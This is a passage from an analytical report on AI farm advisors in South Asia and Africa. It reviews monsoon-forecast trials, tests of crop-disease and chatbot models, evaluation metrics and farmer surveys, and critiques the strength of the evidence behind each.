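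The ministry texted these forecasts to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, in five languages. That year the monsoon stalled for nearly three weeks while crossing the country. The forecasts had predicted the pause, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. This is encouraging, because a crop calendar based on average dates could not have warned farmers of the pause. But this was only one season, and the university that reported the success also led the evaluation of the models.

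Much less is known about what farmers did with the forecasts. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31% to 52% of farmers in phone surveys in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly the timing of land preparation and sowing. The reported figures include no comparison group, and many farmers would have changed their plans anyway when the monsoon stalled. As in the lime trials, some may also have overstated what they did. The government still treats the figures as evidence that the forecasts worked, and it planned to expand the program in 2026, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. Neither report gives any effect on harvests or incomes.

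In May 2026, already expecting a dry year, the India Meteorological Department launched an AI forecast for 3,196 blocks, the administrative areas below a district. Every Wednesday, it gives the chances that the monsoon will arrive over the following four weeks (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). By late June, rainfall was 43% below normal and officials had flagged 315 districts as vulnerable (Srivastava, 2026, *43% Less Rain*).

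*When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) recounts that the department had also predicted in mid-May that the monsoon would reach Kerala five days early, but the monsoon came late. The new block forecasts predict different dates, so this error doesn't count against them. Their bigger limitation is that they predict when the monsoon will start, not how much rain will follow. When Burlig and colleagues wrote, no accurate local forecast of the season's total rain existed. Saha and colleagues add that farmers without irrigation have less time to sow when rains are erratic, and that the local advice they get is weak.

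### Why one season may not predict the next

Researchers can add thousands of farmers to a trial, but all of them live through the same few seasons. The economists Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry have written about this problem, and both Indian trials cite them. A harvest depends on the farmer's decisions and on that year's shocks, so the measured effect of advice partly reflects the year in which researchers happened to measure it. As a rough model,

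variance of the estimate = S²/T + F²/n

A trial's estimate of the average effect of advice is uncertain because the effect varies between seasons and because farmers differ. Adding more farmers reduces only the uncertainty from differences between farmers. Suppose advice raises yields by 4% on average, but the effect varies between seasons with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. One season's result could then easily be anywhere from −4% to +12%, even with a million farmers. Researchers would need about 15 seasons to estimate the average effect to within about 2 points. The confidence intervals that trials report usually leave out the uncertainty from variation between seasons.

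The Odisha trial shows how much this could matter. With 30% of farmers in areas of heavy rain, the 2021 estimates imply an average harvest gain of

0.30 × 199 + 0.70 × 28 ≈ 79 kg

or about 3.3%. Across the state, excess rain affects only 6% of farmers in an average year. With that share, the same estimates imply a gain of 38 kg, or 1.6%. The service would be just as good, but a trial in an ordinary year would find half the benefit and probably could not distinguish it from zero.

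Cole and colleagues similarly adjust their cost-benefit estimate. In 2021, when heavy rain hit 21% of farmers across the state, the service brought farmers in those areas about $9 in extra profit for every dollar spent on the whole program. If heavy rain had hit the average 6% of farmers, the return would have been less than $3, with a 95% range from almost nothing to about $5.50. The researchers still expect a long-run return of about 10 to 1, because the service now reaches more farmers at a lower cost per farmer. But that forecast depends on the profit they measured after one storm, in five districts, recurring after other storms.

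The two seasons also had no major weather event in common, so the trial's evidence on heavy rain comes only from 2021 and its evidence on drought only from 2022. Researchers could learn more by running the same trial in regions with different weather or by keeping a control group for many years, though it is hard to justify withholding a useful service for that long.

### When new information helps

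The results are consistent with the idea that advice helps in an abnormal season if news of the change reaches the advisor, and then the farmer, in time for her to act. The monsoon forecast came before farmers in Telangana had committed their land. A drought develops over weeks, so farmers have time to call the hotline and agronomists have time to respond. After heavy rain, a farmer can still drain her field or replace the fertilizer that washed away. When the Mahanadi overflowed, the agronomists had no warning to pass on, and farmers could have done little even if they had been warned.

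The cyclone results are harder to explain this way, because forecasters predicted the storm and the service's advice for cyclones was to cover the crop or harvest early. In the affected areas, farmers offered the service harvested 4.6% more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. A few days may be too little time for a family to harvest by hand, especially when all their neighbors need workers too.

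Another possibility is that much of the benefit came from advice that did not depend on new information. Precision Development's *Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) lists precautions such as drought-tolerant seed alongside warnings before bad weather and remedies after it. An agronomist can recommend tolerant seed every spring without knowing what the weather will be. In 2021, farmers offered the service replaced more of their seed and used more zinc, which can help rice when it has too much or too little water. These steps may have protected their crops regardless of later advice.

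The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not record when farmers took each step. A trial could separate them by giving every farmer the same precautionary advice and sending weather updates to a random half. The results would show developers of AI advisors whether to spend money on live data or on better standard advice.

Live data would not help farmers who missed the messages. In the first season, farmers who were offered Ama Krushi answered 55% of its calls and heard at least four fifths of the message in 24% of them all. If an urgent warning did no better, a single call would convey most of it to about one farmer in four. A chatbot with a live weather feed might reach even fewer in time if it waited for farmers to ask.

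## Tests of AI models on local crops, questions and languages

A trial that follows farmers to harvest takes at least a season, but developers can test an AI model in a day by giving it photos or questions and comparing its answers with an expert's. Such tests can show whether a model still works on crops, words and places that are new to it, but not whether a farmer ends up better off.

### Crop photos from the laboratory and the field

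In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained an image classifier on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 photos of single leaves, face up on a plain background. It chose among 38 combinations of crop and disease. It got 99.35% right on photos held back from training, but only 31.4% on 121 photos that the researchers found online. When they gave the classifier the crop's name, which a farmer would know, its accuracy on the online photos rose to 47.9%. They expected that more varied training photos would raise it substantially.

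Training on more varied photos helps, but recent tests still find large drops in performance. Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, combined PlantVillage with five collections from India, Ghana, Uganda and Tanzania. They scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a model misses a disease or names one that isn't there. A model trained on PlantVillage alone scored 99% on PlantVillage and 13% on PlantDoc, an Indian collection with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. Training on all six collections raised the PlantDoc score to 40%.

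That improvement is less encouraging than it looks because the combined training set included four fifths of PlantDoc's own photos, so PlantDoc was no longer new to the model. A model trained only on those roughly 2,000 photos scored 58%. Part of the gap may be because the combined model had more crops and diseases to choose from. Still, there is no sign that the roughly 130,000 photos from elsewhere improved results on PlantDoc.

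The study's scores for single crops are also hard to interpret. The combined model scores only 65% for maize diseases in the PlantVillage photos. PlantVillage covers only four of the study's six maize classes, so a perfect model that received zero for the two missing classes would score 67%. Missing classes may also explain the low maize scores of 49% to 55% in the three African collections.

*AgriPath* (2026) reports an even steeper fall. Classifiers trained only on laboratory photos scored above 96 in the laboratory and below 7 in the field. Adding field photos to the training set raised the field score to between 70 and 75. The same classifiers scored above 91 on laboratory and field photos together, so a developer who published only that figure would hide how much worse they did in the field.

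If photos of the same field are in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognizing the soil or the light. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) describes a stricter test with 223,073 photos from 23 fields. The training and test photos came from different fields or, for a few diseases, from different seasons.

Better model designs close some of the gap. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) found that vision transformers, a newer type of network that takes in the whole image at once, handled field photos better than older networks did. But a new region changes the diseases and crop varieties as well as the background. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which introduces a collection of expert-checked photos from Bangladesh, points out that the diseases and varieties there differ from those in PlantVillage.

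### General models and farmers' photos

Many advisors now send photos to a general-purpose AI model instead of a classifier built for crops. *BananaVLM* (2026) tested five of Google's Gemini models on banana photos. The models recognized the plant at least 90% of the time, but the best named the disease correctly only 42% of the time. On a second set of photos from different conditions, the best result was 24%. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on about 800 local photos did better than any of the Gemini models.

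The paper's conclusion that general progress in AI doesn't help with this task is too strong. It is based on Gemini 3 Flash doing no better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first set, but Flash is Google's cheaper line of models, and Gemini 3 Flash had the best score of the five on the second, harder set. General models can also look up some of the information they lack. In *SAGE* (2026), researchers gave a general model written descriptions of each disease's symptoms, along with reference photos. The descriptions raised accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points across four crops, without any training.

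A model can also fail to give any diagnosis. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026) compares seven systems for FarmerChat on 10,335 images. The language models gave no diagnosis for 15% to 45% of the images that had an agreed label, and Plantix, the diagnosis service in the existing system, gave none for 36%. Giving no diagnosis can be the right response to a blurred photo, but leaving these cases out of the accuracy calculation overstates how often farmers get a correct answer.

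The labels in this test also have a problem. GPT-5.4, one of the seven systems tested, voted on the correct diagnosis, so its score partly measures how often its answers match its own votes.

### How developers score a written answer

A written answer is harder to score than a diagnosis because it can be partly right. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes DG-EVAL, Digital Green's method for scoring such answers. DG-EVAL uses a language model to split both the advisor's answer and an expert's answer into single facts. For example, advice to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, becomes four facts: the amount, the number of doses and the timing of each dose.

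The method then looks for matches in meaning. "Three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days after transplanting", but "apply urea after transplanting" doesn't match a fact that includes the dose and date. A separate check looks for contradictions, such as an answer that recommends 5 ml of an insecticide per liter of water when the expert recommends 0.5 ml.

Suppose the expert's answer contains 8 facts and the advisor states 10, of which 6 match the expert's and 1 contradicts them. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that the advisor covered, and precision is the share of the advisor's facts that match:

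Recall = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Precision = 6 / 10 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The F1 score is the same whether the contradiction is a sowing date a few days off or a pesticide dose ten times the safe level. It would still be 0.67 if there were no contradiction and all four unmatched facts were good advice that the expert had left out. A developer who chooses between two models only by F1 could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

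### Results for Bihar before and after fine-tuning

Four agricultural experts corrected AI answers to 11,966 questions about farming in Bihar. Singh and colleagues used three quarters of the questions for training and tested models on 1,197 others.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
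| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on expert answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on expert and synthetic answers | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

The average expert answer contained about nine facts. GPT-4o Mini covered two or three of them before fine-tuning and four or five afterwards. Its precision fell, which Singh and colleagues accept because they consider a missing dose or safety step worse than a slightly inaccurate extra detail. Precision alone is a poor guide, since Llama 3 8B reached 94% with answers that contained very little information.

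Adding more training data did not always help. When the researchers mixed in synthetic answers, many of them written by AI, F1 dropped to 45.5% with 42,000 examples and to 33.0% with 62,000, which is worse than no fine-tuning. F1 recovered to 52.7% with 130,000.

In a blind comparison, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini in 203 of 308 cases. But some of its F1 gain probably comes from writing longer, more detailed answers in the style of the experts who also wrote the test answers. Two general scoring methods, which check answers against Wikipedia or retrieved documents, rated the fine-tuned model slightly lower than the original. Singh and colleagues think these methods lack the local knowledge needed to detect the improvement, but acknowledge that the model's claims may just have become harder to verify.

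The evidence on safety is limited. On 200 pesticide questions, the original models contradicted experts in 3.2% of answers. This fell to 1.4% when the models were fine-tuned and a second model rewrote their answers to include safety advice. The drop is from about six answers to three, which could easily be chance. Even at the lower rate, a service that answered 100,000 pesticide questions would contradict experts about 1,400 times.

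The fine-tuned model did best on irrigation (average F1 of 61%) and worst on when to harvest vegetables (23%). The researchers did not compare it with a system that retrieves documents, the design most AI advisors use, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning would improve on that design.

### When experts and AI judges give high marks

The five advisor projects in Kenya and Bihar produced a more favorable result. Collis and colleagues tested several language models on 114 questions, some chosen by agronomists and others taken from 28,896 that farmers had asked. The agronomists rated every model highly for correctness, completeness, relevance, practicality and clarity, and the differences between models were not statistically significant.

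All the models may have been good, or the test may have been too easy or too small to tell them apart. An agronomist can also overlook what a fluent answer leaves out, which a list of expected facts would reveal. Collis and colleagues found that an AI judge's ratings were similar to the agronomists' on average but agreed only weakly or moderately on individual answers. They consider the AI judge good enough for a broad assessment but not for choosing between similar models.

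AI judges can be badly wrong about safety. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) used an AI judge to grade Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to general farming questions in Bengali. The judge gave them an average of 4.96 out of 5 for helpfulness and almost 5 for safety, but a simple check of the numbers in the same answers flagged 37% of them as unsupported.

Collis and colleagues have kept their 114 questions private so that AI companies can't train models on them. Digital Green has published its much larger set, which lets other researchers check its work, but later models may score well because they were trained on the answers.

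### Retrieved documents and farmers' own words

Most advisors try to prevent errors by giving the model documents to answer from. To test how well this works without search errors, Reza and colleagues wrote questions about crop treatments from Bangladeshi government publications and gave six models the exact passage that contained each answer. In 4% to 7% of cases, the models still named a chemical or dose that the passage did not support.

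Some of these answers may have been harmless, since another product could also work, but a farmer has no way to tell which ones are safe. The models gave exactly the right chemical, dose and unit in only 31% to 54% of cases, though some correct answers failed this strict standard because they were worded differently.

For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the passage even raised the rate of unsupported chemical advice from 1.7% to 5.5% of cases, because the model recommended treatments more often. To judge an advisor's safety, a developer needs to know both its error rate and how often it gives advice.

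The search can also return the wrong passage. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) found that safety questions written in formal language, with product codes and official variety names, shared 1.6 times as much wording with the right document as farmers' questions did. This makes the right document easier to find, so a safety test in official language is likely to overstate how well the system handles farmers' own questions. The researchers also left out 100 of their 400 farmer questions because labelers could not agree on which document held the answer. An advisor may be most likely to fail on those questions.

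Fine-tuning did not solve this problem in Bangladesh. Reza and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on questions and answers from the government publications. On new questions from the same source, the wording of its answers overlapped with the official ones three times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's did. On 350 questions from farmers, collected in interviews and online, it scored about half as high as Gemini. It had probably learned to reproduce the style of official manuals, which helps less with short questions that leave out important details.

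### Speech and translation

Tests of separate components can miss errors that appear when developers combine them. The Gikuyu speech recognizer did poorly once joined to a translation model, probably because accent marks confused the translation. The marks also complicate the test. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, and the correct transcripts used only one form of the mark, so the test could mark a transcript wrong even if any Gikuyu reader would accept it.

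Developers therefore need to test the whole service, from a farmer's recording to the answer she hears. The tests in Bihar and Bangladesh don't do this. Singh and colleagues used mostly English questions, so their results don't show how well the service would work for callers who speak Hindi or Bhojpuri. Reza and colleagues included six Bengali dialects but kept chemical names, doses and numbers the same in all of them, so their test can't detect when a speech model gets the name of a pesticide wrong.

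Collis and colleagues report that two newer models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, do substantially better than earlier ones on some tasks in some, but not all, of the less widely used languages.

### Pesticide rules and human review in Ghana

Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, argues that developers should evaluate the system and process around a model, not just the model. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, partly do this for Pezego, an AI advisor on crop pests in Ghana. Pezego searches a database of registered pesticides before drafting an answer. Other AI steps then check the draft against rules on permitted ingredients, doses and crop growth stages. A government extension officer approves or edits it before the farmer sees it.

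Pezego also stores approved answers and reuses them for similar cases. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly. The system then calculates

similarity = 0.6 × match in location + 0.4 × match in the description of the damage

and reuses the stored answer if the result is at least 0.83. If the location matches perfectly, the description needs a score of only 0.575. A lower threshold would let the system reuse more answers, but more of them would break a rule.

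Li and colleagues compared Pezego with simpler designs on 1,240 simulated cases, all using the same small language model, GPT-5.4 nano.

| Design | Answers that followed every rule | Usefulness score | Time within which 95% of answers were ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 78% | 8.4 seconds |
| With retrieved documents | 71% | 84% | 12.1 seconds |
| With a pesticide database | 83% | 88% | 14.8 seconds |
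| With AI checks on the draft | 89% | 90% | 28.6 seconds |
| Pezego, with reuse of approved answers | 94% | 95% | 12.9 seconds |

The rule score addresses the weakness of F1 because an answer fails if it breaks even one rule. Most of the improvement came from the design. With all the safeguards, a weaker open model followed every rule in 86% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4 nano alone. Still, about 74 of Pezego's 1,240 answers broke at least one rule.

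Li and colleagues credit the shorter delay to reuse, which covered 60% of cases. But their figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the other 40% still went through the slow process and should include the slowest 5% of cases. The reported times also exclude the officer's review, which could take hours. A farmer whose case matches a stored answer gets a reply almost immediately, while one with an unusual problem has to wait.

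An AI judge scored these cases. Li and colleagues checked it against officers' decisions on 135 reports from training workshops. The officers had substantially changed 19 of the drafts, and in 16 of these they had changed the pesticide or dose or added a local brand name. The judge caught 16 of the 19 changed drafts. The officers accepted the other 116, but this doesn't prove that those drafts were right, because a busy officer may approve a plausible mistake. The researchers could have tested for this by deliberately adding errors and counting how many the officers caught.

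Reviewing reports takes a lot of staff time. The officers in the pilot each served about 1,480 farmers on average. If every farmer sent one report a season and each review took five minutes, an officer would spend about 123 hours on reviews. Reusing answers for 60% of reports would cut this to about 50 hours, but nobody would check whether a stored answer still suited the season, and the similarity formula doesn't include the date or the weather.

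### Which remedies work for which kind of shift

Curated documents and fine-tuning mainly help with unfamiliar inputs, such as local crops and farm vocabulary. Documents are easier to update when the facts change. If the government bans a pesticide, staff can replace a document the same day, but a fine-tuned model keeps recommending the product until developers retrain it. Singh and colleagues estimate that pesticide approvals and resistance change within one to three years. They suggest using fine-tuning for stable principles and documents for information that changes quickly.

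Neither remedy tells a model that an outbreak has begun. In the earlier armyworm example, a photo of ragged leaves meant armyworm 17% of the time in a quiet year and 80% in an outbreak. Developers can correct for this without retraining the classifier if they know how common the pest has become. The odds that any field has armyworm rise from 5:95 to 50:50, a factor of 19, and multiplying the odds for the photo by the same factor gives

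0.21 × 19 ≈ 4, or a chance of 80%

To do this, they need recent local counts. An advisor could estimate these from farmers' questions, much as clusters of calls to the hotline in Odisha revealed problems, and confirm them with a few field visits.

Asking the farmer for missing facts can help with all three kinds of shift. Her answers can identify an unfamiliar crop, reveal that her neighbors have the same pest, or show that last week's spray failed. But models rarely ask. In the Bengali test, the best model asked for the missing fact in only 21% of the cases that called for it.

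Training may make this worse. In 323 cases where the fine-tuned Bengali model should have asked for more information or declined to answer, it did so only once. Reza and colleagues had trained it only on questions with answers, which probably taught it always to answer. They compared it with other models but not with the same model before fine-tuning, so they can't be sure of the cause. Developers could also train the model on questions it should decline, but the researchers did not test this.

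Declining makes sense when a wrong answer would cost much more than a right one would gain. If right advice gains the farmer G, wrong advice costs her L, and no advice leaves her where she was, the advisor should answer only if its chance of being right is above

L / (G + L)

If a right answer gains the farmer $20 and a wrong one loses $60, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. This rule can protect farmers from wrong answers to unfamiliar photos and garbled questions, provided the model's confidence drops in those cases. It doesn't protect them when a pesticide has stopped working, because the model's confidence comes from years when the pesticide worked, and it will keep recommending the pesticide with the same confidence.

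Referring farmers to a person is the best protection against that kind of change. An extension officer may hear from several farmers that a product has failed long before anyone updates a document. But the AI advisor may not refer a question about a familiar pest with a standard treatment, because it doesn't seem to need an expert.

### Whether stronger general models have narrowed the gap

Stronger models have probably narrowed the gap in language and general farming knowledge. In Bihar, Gemini 1.5 Pro had no local training but came within four points of the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini's F1 score. But size alone did not predict performance, as two very large models, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2, scored below 24%. Only about half of the content in their answers was relevant to the question, so the prompt may not have suited them.

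Most of these tests used models that were already old or that developers chose because they were cheap. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026, which may be much better at interpreting photos or detecting that a question lacks a key fact. Even a model with excellent general knowledge of farming will still need someone to supply local data, such as which pesticides a district's shops have in stock or whether a pest became resistant last month.

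### Why a fixed question set misses next season's pest

A fixed set of questions is useful for comparing models, but its answers go out of date. Suppose 30 of 1,000 test questions concern a caterpillar that has become resistant to the insecticide in the expert answers. An advisor updated to recommend something else could lose three percentage points, while one that repeats last year's advice would get full marks on those questions. If the updated advisor also warned farmers against the old insecticide, the warning would count as a serious contradiction under DG-EVAL's rules.

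The specialist image models in the FarmerChat comparison choose from a fixed list of 285 diagnoses, so they can't identify a new pest that isn't on the list. A test built from the same list would show no drop in accuracy when that pest arrived, because the test wouldn't include it.

Developers can reduce this problem by training a model on data up to one season and testing it on the next, and by continuing to add recent questions. Digital Green already sends its experts questions that are common or unusual, or on which the model has low confidence. That should catch a new pest once enough farmers describe it, but it is less likely to catch resistance in a familiar pest, because resistance doesn't change what farmers ask. To find out whether a spray still works, someone has to ask farmers who have used it whether the caterpillars died.

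## Surveys and usage records from deployed chatbots

Developers and funders have started asking farmers who use AI advisors what they did with the advice. The answers are mostly enthusiastic. They help identify where farmers get stuck and what they want help with, but are weak evidence that an advisor leaves farmers better off.

### Satisfaction in Kenya and Bihar

The survey firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 farmers, 38% of them women, about the five AI advisors built for Kenya and Bihar. Collis and colleagues report an average net promoter score of about 60. To calculate this score, interviewers ask how likely a farmer is to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. Farmers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 6 or less are detractors, and

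score = % promoters − % detractors

Other digital farm services surveyed by the firm average 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. But the score doesn't show how many users are unhappy. A service can score 60 with 60% promoters and no detractors, or with 80% promoters and 20% detractors.

Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. Collis and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice did not always fit the farmer's situation. An advisor could avoid some of these cases by asking about the farmer's budget first, but other farmers need a loan or a better-stocked shop more than different advice.

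A third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling said so more often. The share among all smallholders is probably higher, because 30% of the people interviewed had a degree from a university, polytechnic or similar institution, a far larger proportion than among smallholders in general.

### What FarmerChat users in Kenya reported

In July and August 2025, 60 Decibels surveyed Kenyan users of FarmerChat. Digital Green supplied a list of 7,131 people who had used the app at least once since January, and interviewers phoned a random sample until they had completed 450 interviews. The *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) reports a net promoter score of 63 (67% promoters minus 4% detractors).

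Seventy percent said they had applied advice from the app in the past 30 days. Of the 137 who had not, most said they planned to do so later, 19% mentioned money, and 7% couldn't get the recommended materials. The last two shares total 26%, much less than the half in the larger survey. The 30-day period may partly explain the difference, since a farmer who asks in July about planting maize may have to wait until October to use the answer.

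Nearly all the farmers (96%) said their way of farming had improved because of FarmerChat, and 78% said it had given them a "much better" season. The survey did not measure yields or incomes, which come up only in individual stories. In one, a man harvested two sacks of beans instead of one after adding manure and testing his soil's acidity.

Some of the answers seem to reflect general goodwill toward the app. Of the farmers who said they had applied all of its advice, 85% felt much more confident in their decisions, compared with 79% of those who said they had applied none. Knowledge can make farmers more confident before they use it, but the gap between the two groups is surprisingly small.

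Only 10% of farmers reported problems with the app, but 59% had a suggestion when interviewers asked what it could improve, so the 10% figure depends on the wording of the question. The problems were mostly slow performance, frequent updates, photos the app couldn't identify and unclear recommendations. One woman photographed insects on her coffee and got no reply, and another learned that the app did not cover avocados. Some farmers had expected to use it for free and found that they needed to buy mobile data. The most common suggestions were more detailed answers and simpler language.

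### Checking actions against logged answers

60 Decibels also compared what farmers said they had done with the advice FarmerChat had given them. Digital Green supplied each farmer's last three questions and the app's replies. Interviewers saw only the questions, so they couldn't prompt farmers with the right answer. They asked whether the farmer remembered a question and what she had done as a result, and analysts later compared her account with the reply.

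Almost all of the 450 farmers remembered asking a question, and about two thirds of those had acted on the reply. The analysts compared 282 of these actions with the advice and found that 39% fully matched it, 41% partly matched it and 20% did not match. So only about a quarter of all the farmers had acted in a way that fully matched a recent recommendation.

Comparing what farmers did with the advice they received is a better measure than asking them whether the advice was useful, and other developers could copy it. But a match doesn't show that the advice changed anything. One farmer asked whether to spray vegetables in the morning or the evening, and FarmerChat explained the advantages of both. The farmer sprayed in the morning, which matched the advice, but spraying in the evening would have matched it too.

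A farmer can also benefit from a change the app did not recommend. Another user asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs. The app recommended at least two or three, with a balance of roughage and concentrates. The farmer reported raising feed from 50 kg to 70 kg a day, and milk production rose from 18 liters to 22. The change was profitable only if the extra four liters of milk were worth more than the extra 20 kg of feed, which the survey did not cover.

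### How far these answers can mislead

A 19% response rate means that the interviewers tried to reach about 2,400 people to get their 450 interviews. The report's margin of error, about 4 percentage points, covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't allow for the possibility that satisfied farmers were more willing to talk. If the share of respondents who applied advice is s, and farmers who applied advice were k times as likely to give an interview as those who did not, the true share is

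t = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If s is 70%, the true share is 54% when k is 2 and 44% when k is 3, but k is unknown. The firm did sample from everyone who had used the app that year, including people who tried it once and gave up, but those people had the least reason to spend 40 minutes discussing it on the phone.

Farmers' politeness to interviewers probably raised the FarmerChat figures too. The interviewers asked about the service by name, as in the lime trials, where farmers reported a larger effect than purchase records showed.

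Among FarmerChat users, 68% said their way of farming had "very much improved", compared with an average of 42% in 60 Decibels' surveys of 48 East African services that provide farm information and advice. Courtesy alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since farmers are presumably polite about all of these services. But the comparison doesn't correct for differences in who uses each service. Half of the FarmerChat users had a university or polytechnic education, and such farmers may have done well with any source of information.

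The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Like the engaged farmers in the photo trial, a farmer who downloads an advice app might have done well without it. Even if she answers honestly, she can't know how her season would have gone without the app. Her neighbors are not a good comparison either, because 79% of users had shared the app's advice with others in the past month.

60 Decibels combines some of these answers into a measure called *meaningful use*. A farmer counts as a meaningful user if she is a promoter, says the service met most or all of her needs, and credits it with a much better season. 61% of FarmerChat users qualified, compared with a Kenyan benchmark of 27%. The firm describes the measure as a predictor of impact, but it consists of three opinions and doesn't include how often a farmer used the app or what she did afterwards.

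### Differences by sex, schooling and phone

Women liked FarmerChat more than men did, but they were no more likely to have used its advice.

| Answer in the Kenyan survey | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Net promoter score | 75 | 57 |
| Found the advice very trustworthy | 90% | 79% |
| Said it met all their farming needs | 51% | 37% |
| Found all of the information easy to understand | 58% | 66% |
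| Applied advice in the past 30 days | 65% | 71% |

The last difference could be due to chance, since the survey included only 124 women. Training may explain why women were more satisfied. Digital Green ran women-only training sessions, and 42% of women had first heard of the app at a training session, compared with 15% of men. If the women were partly rating their trainers, the app would probably get lower scores from women who receive no training.

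Understanding is more closely related to action. About 71% of farmers who understood most or all of the information had applied advice, compared with 51% of those who understood less. (60 Decibels presents these as the shares who did *not* apply it, but this must be a mistake, because only 30% of all respondents had not.) More educated farmers may find it easier both to understand the advice and to pay for inputs, so simpler wording would not necessarily close the whole gap.

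A survey of app users is especially misleading about whether farmers prefer voice or text, because it leaves out people whose phones can't run the app. In Kenya, 50% of men and 42% of women have a smartphone, according to figures 60 Decibels cites. Of the FarmerChat users surveyed, 80% named text search as one of the most useful features and 19% named voice. But *Error 404 farmer not found* (2025) cites field studies in Kenya and Zambia in which people with basic phones strongly preferred voice, because small screens, worn-out keys and typing on twelve buttons made text messages tedious. A developer who relied only on the survey could conclude that voice is not worth the expense.

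Family members often share a phone. An advisor that treats each phone number as one farmer may answer a woman's question about her beans using information about her husband's maize.

Boukaka, Geoffrey and colleagues report in *A phone in every pocket, a farming app in almost none* that about seven in ten farming households in two of Kenya's main potato-growing counties own a smartphone, but few of them use farming apps. To learn why, researchers have to interview people who don't use the apps.

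Nigeria's statistics bureau and the World Bank interviewed 1,374 farmers about the 2023–24 season. 60 Decibels reports that two in five had used a digital farm service at least once and another 35% had heard of one. Use did not differ significantly between men and women or between farmers with and without access to a smartphone, but farmers under 35 were more likely to use these services. The figures cover digital services of every kind, so they don't show that AI advisors reach women and farmers without smartphone access as well as they reach other farmers.

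### What developers learned from field trials

Developers who test an advisor with farmers find failures that few users would report in a survey. Farm Vaidya, an Indian company, built a voice advisor for speakers of Telugu, a language of southeastern India. Babu and Ramadugo report in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* that the open-source speech models the company tried had error rates of 50% or more because of dialect, slang and farm noise.

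The company's staff went from village to village recording conversations and collected more than 5,000 local terms for crops and pests that were in no textbook or dataset. They found that the advisor sometimes gave wrong doses, left out part of an answer or skipped a question it needed to ask. The company restricted the advisor to university and government documents and rewrote its instructions so that it would ask such questions. Farmers complained that even correct answers sounded unnatural, so the company trained the models on recorded conversations between farmers and scientists.

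The advisor then handled more than 5,000 minutes of live conversation in Telugu and Tamil, or about 1,000 calls if each lasted five minutes. That is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If one call in 2,000 led to a dangerous dose, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case in 1,000 calls. Babu and Ramadugo don't report how often the revised advisor gave a wrong dose, or its error rate in recognizing speech. They write that it can now help farmers improve their yields and incomes, but they give no measurements of either. Ramadugo is the company's chief executive, and the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), where Babu is a research fellow emeritus, advised the project.

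GSMA's *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap* describes early tests, in three states, of an AI hotline from the Nigerian company Crop2Cash. The hotline gave relevant advice on growing maize and cassava, but its pest advice, speech clarity and handling of local dialects needed more work. An advisor most needs to notice changes from one season to the next when answering pest questions.

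IFPRI and Digital Green have tested FarmerChat with users in India and Kenya, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. The first phase of IFPRI's program examined data quality, gender balance and trust, and a second phase, from 2025 to 2027, focuses on usability, trust and inclusion. User tests like these can show whether a farmer can find the microphone button and understand the reply, but researchers must also ask about her land, money and labor to learn whether the advice suits her farm.

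An answer can be correct and clear but useless to a farmer who can't carry it out. IFPRI's *Rethinking digital inclusion* quotes a woman in Odisha who described herself as "old and alone", did all her fieldwork herself, and wanted advice she could act on. A recommendation that needs three people for a day would not help her, and she might never tell the advisor why she ignored it.

### Help with selling in northern Nigeria

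Surveys can also show that an advisor is pursuing the wrong goal. Most farm advisors concentrate on growing crops, but the Nigerian farmers in IFPRI's November 2026 post valued digital advice more for helping them sell crops than for helping them grow them. The post apparently draws on an IFPRI working paper that combines several kinds of evidence on a private advisory platform in northern Nigeria. The platform is probably Crop2Cash, the Nigerian case in IFPRI's *Private sector-led digital agricultural extension for smallholder farmers*.

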